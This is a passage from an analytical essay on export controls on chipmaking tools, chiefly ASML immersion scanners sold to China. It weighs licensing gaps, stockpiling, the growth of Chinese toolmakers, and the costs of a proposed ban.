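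It is hard to show that the controls on immersion scanners have reduced Chinese chip production much. The Dutch government cut off China's access to the best models in 2023, but Chinese fabs imported about 180 of the next-best model in two years, which can make 7 nm chips. Huawei needs only a handful of scanners to print its logic dies. The ban on extreme ultraviolet scanners, the loss of TSMC as a supplier and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory probably explain most of China's shortfall in AI chips.

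### Gaps between countries and early buying

American toolmakers cut their sales to restricted Chinese companies, but ASML and Tokyo Electron increased theirs. The committee counts a company as restricted if it is on any of three US lists, which cover exports, investment and military links. Sales to such companies were not necessarily illegal. Counting only buyers that were already on a list when they bought, combined sales by Applied Materials, Lam and KLA fell by 56 per cent between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to restricted companies and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion, together more than five times the total for the three American companies.

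Some of the gaps were in the US controls. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on the lists fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all the companies that were on the lists by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that new buyers had replaced the old ones before US officials identified them. The Commerce Department also approved many exports. From 2021 to 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates, and officials approved 110 and refused 22. Most of the approved machines were probably for older chips, because the rules for SMIC allowed such machines case by case.

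Fedasiuk and Torres argue that delay also mattered. The United States acted in October 2022, but the Netherlands did not add the NXT:1980i to its control list until September 2024, which gave Chinese fabs two years to stockpile. The near-tripling of orders fits that account, though ASML says part of the surge came from delivering machines in 2024 that customers had ordered earlier, when it could not build enough.

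Chinese-owned fabs imported about 89 more NXT:1980i scanners in 2025, almost as many as in 2024, even though each now needed a Dutch licence. Stockpiling before the deadline can't explain these imports, and the Dutch government evidently approved many of the licence applications. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the government has not published its criteria for deciding which fabs may have the scanners. If the aim was to limit the number of scanners in China, continued licensing has undermined it more than the two-year delay did.

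### The growth of Chinese toolmakers

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from less than 10 per cent in 2021 to more than 25 per cent in 2026, according to Bernstein figures quoted by Hindustan Times. Most of the increase is recent, as Bernstein put the share at 16 per cent in 2024 and 21 per cent in 2025, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (2026).

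Tom's Hardware, citing DIGITIMES, reports higher figures, with Chinese companies supplying 25 per cent of the equipment in use in Chinese fabs in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. The two sets of figures can't measure the same thing, because if Chinese companies made only about a fifth of the equipment sold in 2025, their share of all equipment in use could not have risen by ten points that year. DIGITIMES may be counting machines rather than their value, which would raise the Chinese share because Chinese companies sell few of the most expensive machines.

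The Chinese government wanted this growth long before the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists targets Beijing published in September 2015, which called for Chinese companies to supply half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nm processes by 2020 and to produce an immersion scanner by 2025. According to the House committee, the state put $52 billion into the chip industry through its investment fund in 2014 and 2019, and an estimated $73 billion in direct funding between 2014 and 2021.

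But the policy had achieved little by the time the controls began. In 2020 Chinese toolmakers had 6 per cent of their home market, according to the committee, far below the 2015 targets. Chinese fabs had little reason to risk their yields on unproven domestic machines when they could buy proven ones from Lam or Applied Materials. The controls gave fabs a reason to try the domestic machines, because they could no longer be sure that an American supplier would be allowed to deliver or repair equipment.

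In the committee's figures, the domestic share rose from 6 per cent in 2020 to 14 per cent in 2023, or about 2.7 points a year. At that pace it would have reached 22 per cent in 2026, a few points below Bernstein's figure. This rough comparison probably understates the effect of the controls, since SMIC was already on the Entity List for most of the earlier period and the broad US controls began in 2022. It also combines data from two sources, but it suggests that much of the growth would have happened without the controls.

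The effects of Chinese policy and the controls are also hard to separate because each influenced the other. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that the state fund's third round gave priority to chipmaking equipment after the United States tightened its rules. The rule that fabs must buy at least half of their new equipment from domestic makers came later still. Beijing might have adopted weaker versions of both policies, or adopted them later, if foreign machines had remained freely available.

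Differences in market share between types of machine support the claim that the controls helped Chinese toolmakers. Their share is highest in areas such as etching and deposition, where American companies lost customers because of the controls, and much lower in lithography, where ASML kept selling. NAURA, which makes both etching and deposition tools, had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, against 6.05 billion in all of 2020. But etchers are also easier to build than scanners, so Chinese companies would probably have done better in etching than in lithography even without the controls.

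### The argument that a ban would backfire

ASML argues that the MATCH Act would repeat this effect in lithography. Dassen said in October 2026 that the act would speed up China's development of rival machines. On the same day, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that without access to the company's tools China would have "a lot more motivation", but still "a very, very long way to go", according to Asianet Newsable. Fouquet's statement weakens ASML's argument, because if China is still far behind after it speeds up, a ban could hold back its chip production for years before it backfires.

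Supporters of the act reply that China will replace foreign tools whatever Washington does. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that limiting sales "will not affect the CCP's goals" because Beijing already gives domestic toolmakers high priority, and adds that they may have all the money they can use. The 2015 targets support this view of the government's motives. But toolmakers also need cooperation from chipmakers, which state money has struggled to buy. Until recently, chipmakers avoided Chinese scanners. A ban would give SMIC a much stronger reason to lend Aishengna a production line and accept months of bad wafers.

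*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous lithography veteran, takes the argument furthest, claiming that selling China some immersion scanners blocks Chinese competitors. It argues that Nikon can't get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs even though they are as good as ASML's, so a Chinese newcomer with a worse machine has no chance while ASML's are on sale. The essay also predicts that the chips China can make with its present scanners will become obsolete, and concludes that Washington has no need to hurry.

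The comparison with Nikon holds for ordinary commercial customers, but the Chinese government can order fabs to buy local machines, and nobody does that for Nikon. Chinese companies also started building immersion scanners while ASML was selling China about 90 a year, so ASML's sales did not stop them from trying, though they may have made it harder to find paying customers. Each further year of imports also adds to the number of AI chips and the amount of HBM that China can make.

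The essay also repeats the warning that Aishengna would inherit ASML's scanners and their data, which is a stronger objection to ending servicing than to ending sales. If Congress banned new scanners but officials licensed basic maintenance, ASML's engineers would stay in the fabs and Aishengna would have less to take over. But the existing scanners would keep making chips, so Washington would have to choose between letting China's scanners wear out and keeping them out of a competitor's hands.

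### The cost to ordinary chips and to research

A ban on scanners would also limit China's output of chips unrelated to AI. Hindustan Times argues that China could not expand its production of 28 nm chips without new immersion scanners. Making older kinds of memory requires the same machines, and the industry is counting on new Chinese supply to bring down soaring prices.

Trade figures show that the chip market is already tight. China's chip exports reached $256.75 billion in the first eight months of 2026, up 103.9 per cent on a year earlier, while the average price per chip rose by 95.8 per cent, according to customs and industry data in Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. The number of chips exported therefore grew by only about 4 per cent (2.039 / 1.958), and nearly all the growth in export value came from higher prices or a shift to more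 expensive chips.

The shortage might not last, because other countries could buy the scanners that China can't. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, predicted that if China were excluded, there would be perhaps "a temporary hiccup" and then "the fabs would be built somewhere else". But a new fab takes years to build and would probably cost more to run outside China, so makers of cars and appliances would pay more in the meantime. Aishengna's 28 nm scanners might eventually fill part of the gap, though the 20 or so planned for 2027 would replace less than a quarter of China's annual imports.

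Toolmakers also warn that they need Chinese sales to pay for research, which is not very convincing in ASML's case. ASML spent €1.3 billion on research and development in the second quarter of 2026, or 14 per cent of its sales, according to its *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026). If it lost 15 per cent of its revenue, as Dassen has warned, and cut research in proportion, it would still spend about €1.1 billion a quarter, more than twice what Nikon spends in a year. It might not have to cut anything soon, since it expects demand to exceed its production capacity in 2027 and 2028.

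Companies that make etching and deposition tools have more to lose. China provided 30 per cent of Applied Materials' revenue in its 2025 financial year, down from 37 per cent the year before, and 34 per cent of Lam's, down from 42 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware. Tokyo Electron depends on China even more. These companies also face stronger Chinese competitors than ASML does, so if they cut research, AMEC or NAURA could catch up sooner. The Chinese companies have financial troubles too. They have been undercutting each other to win orders from Chinese fabs, and AMEC's gross margin fell to 39.2 per cent in 2025 even though its revenue grew by more than a third.
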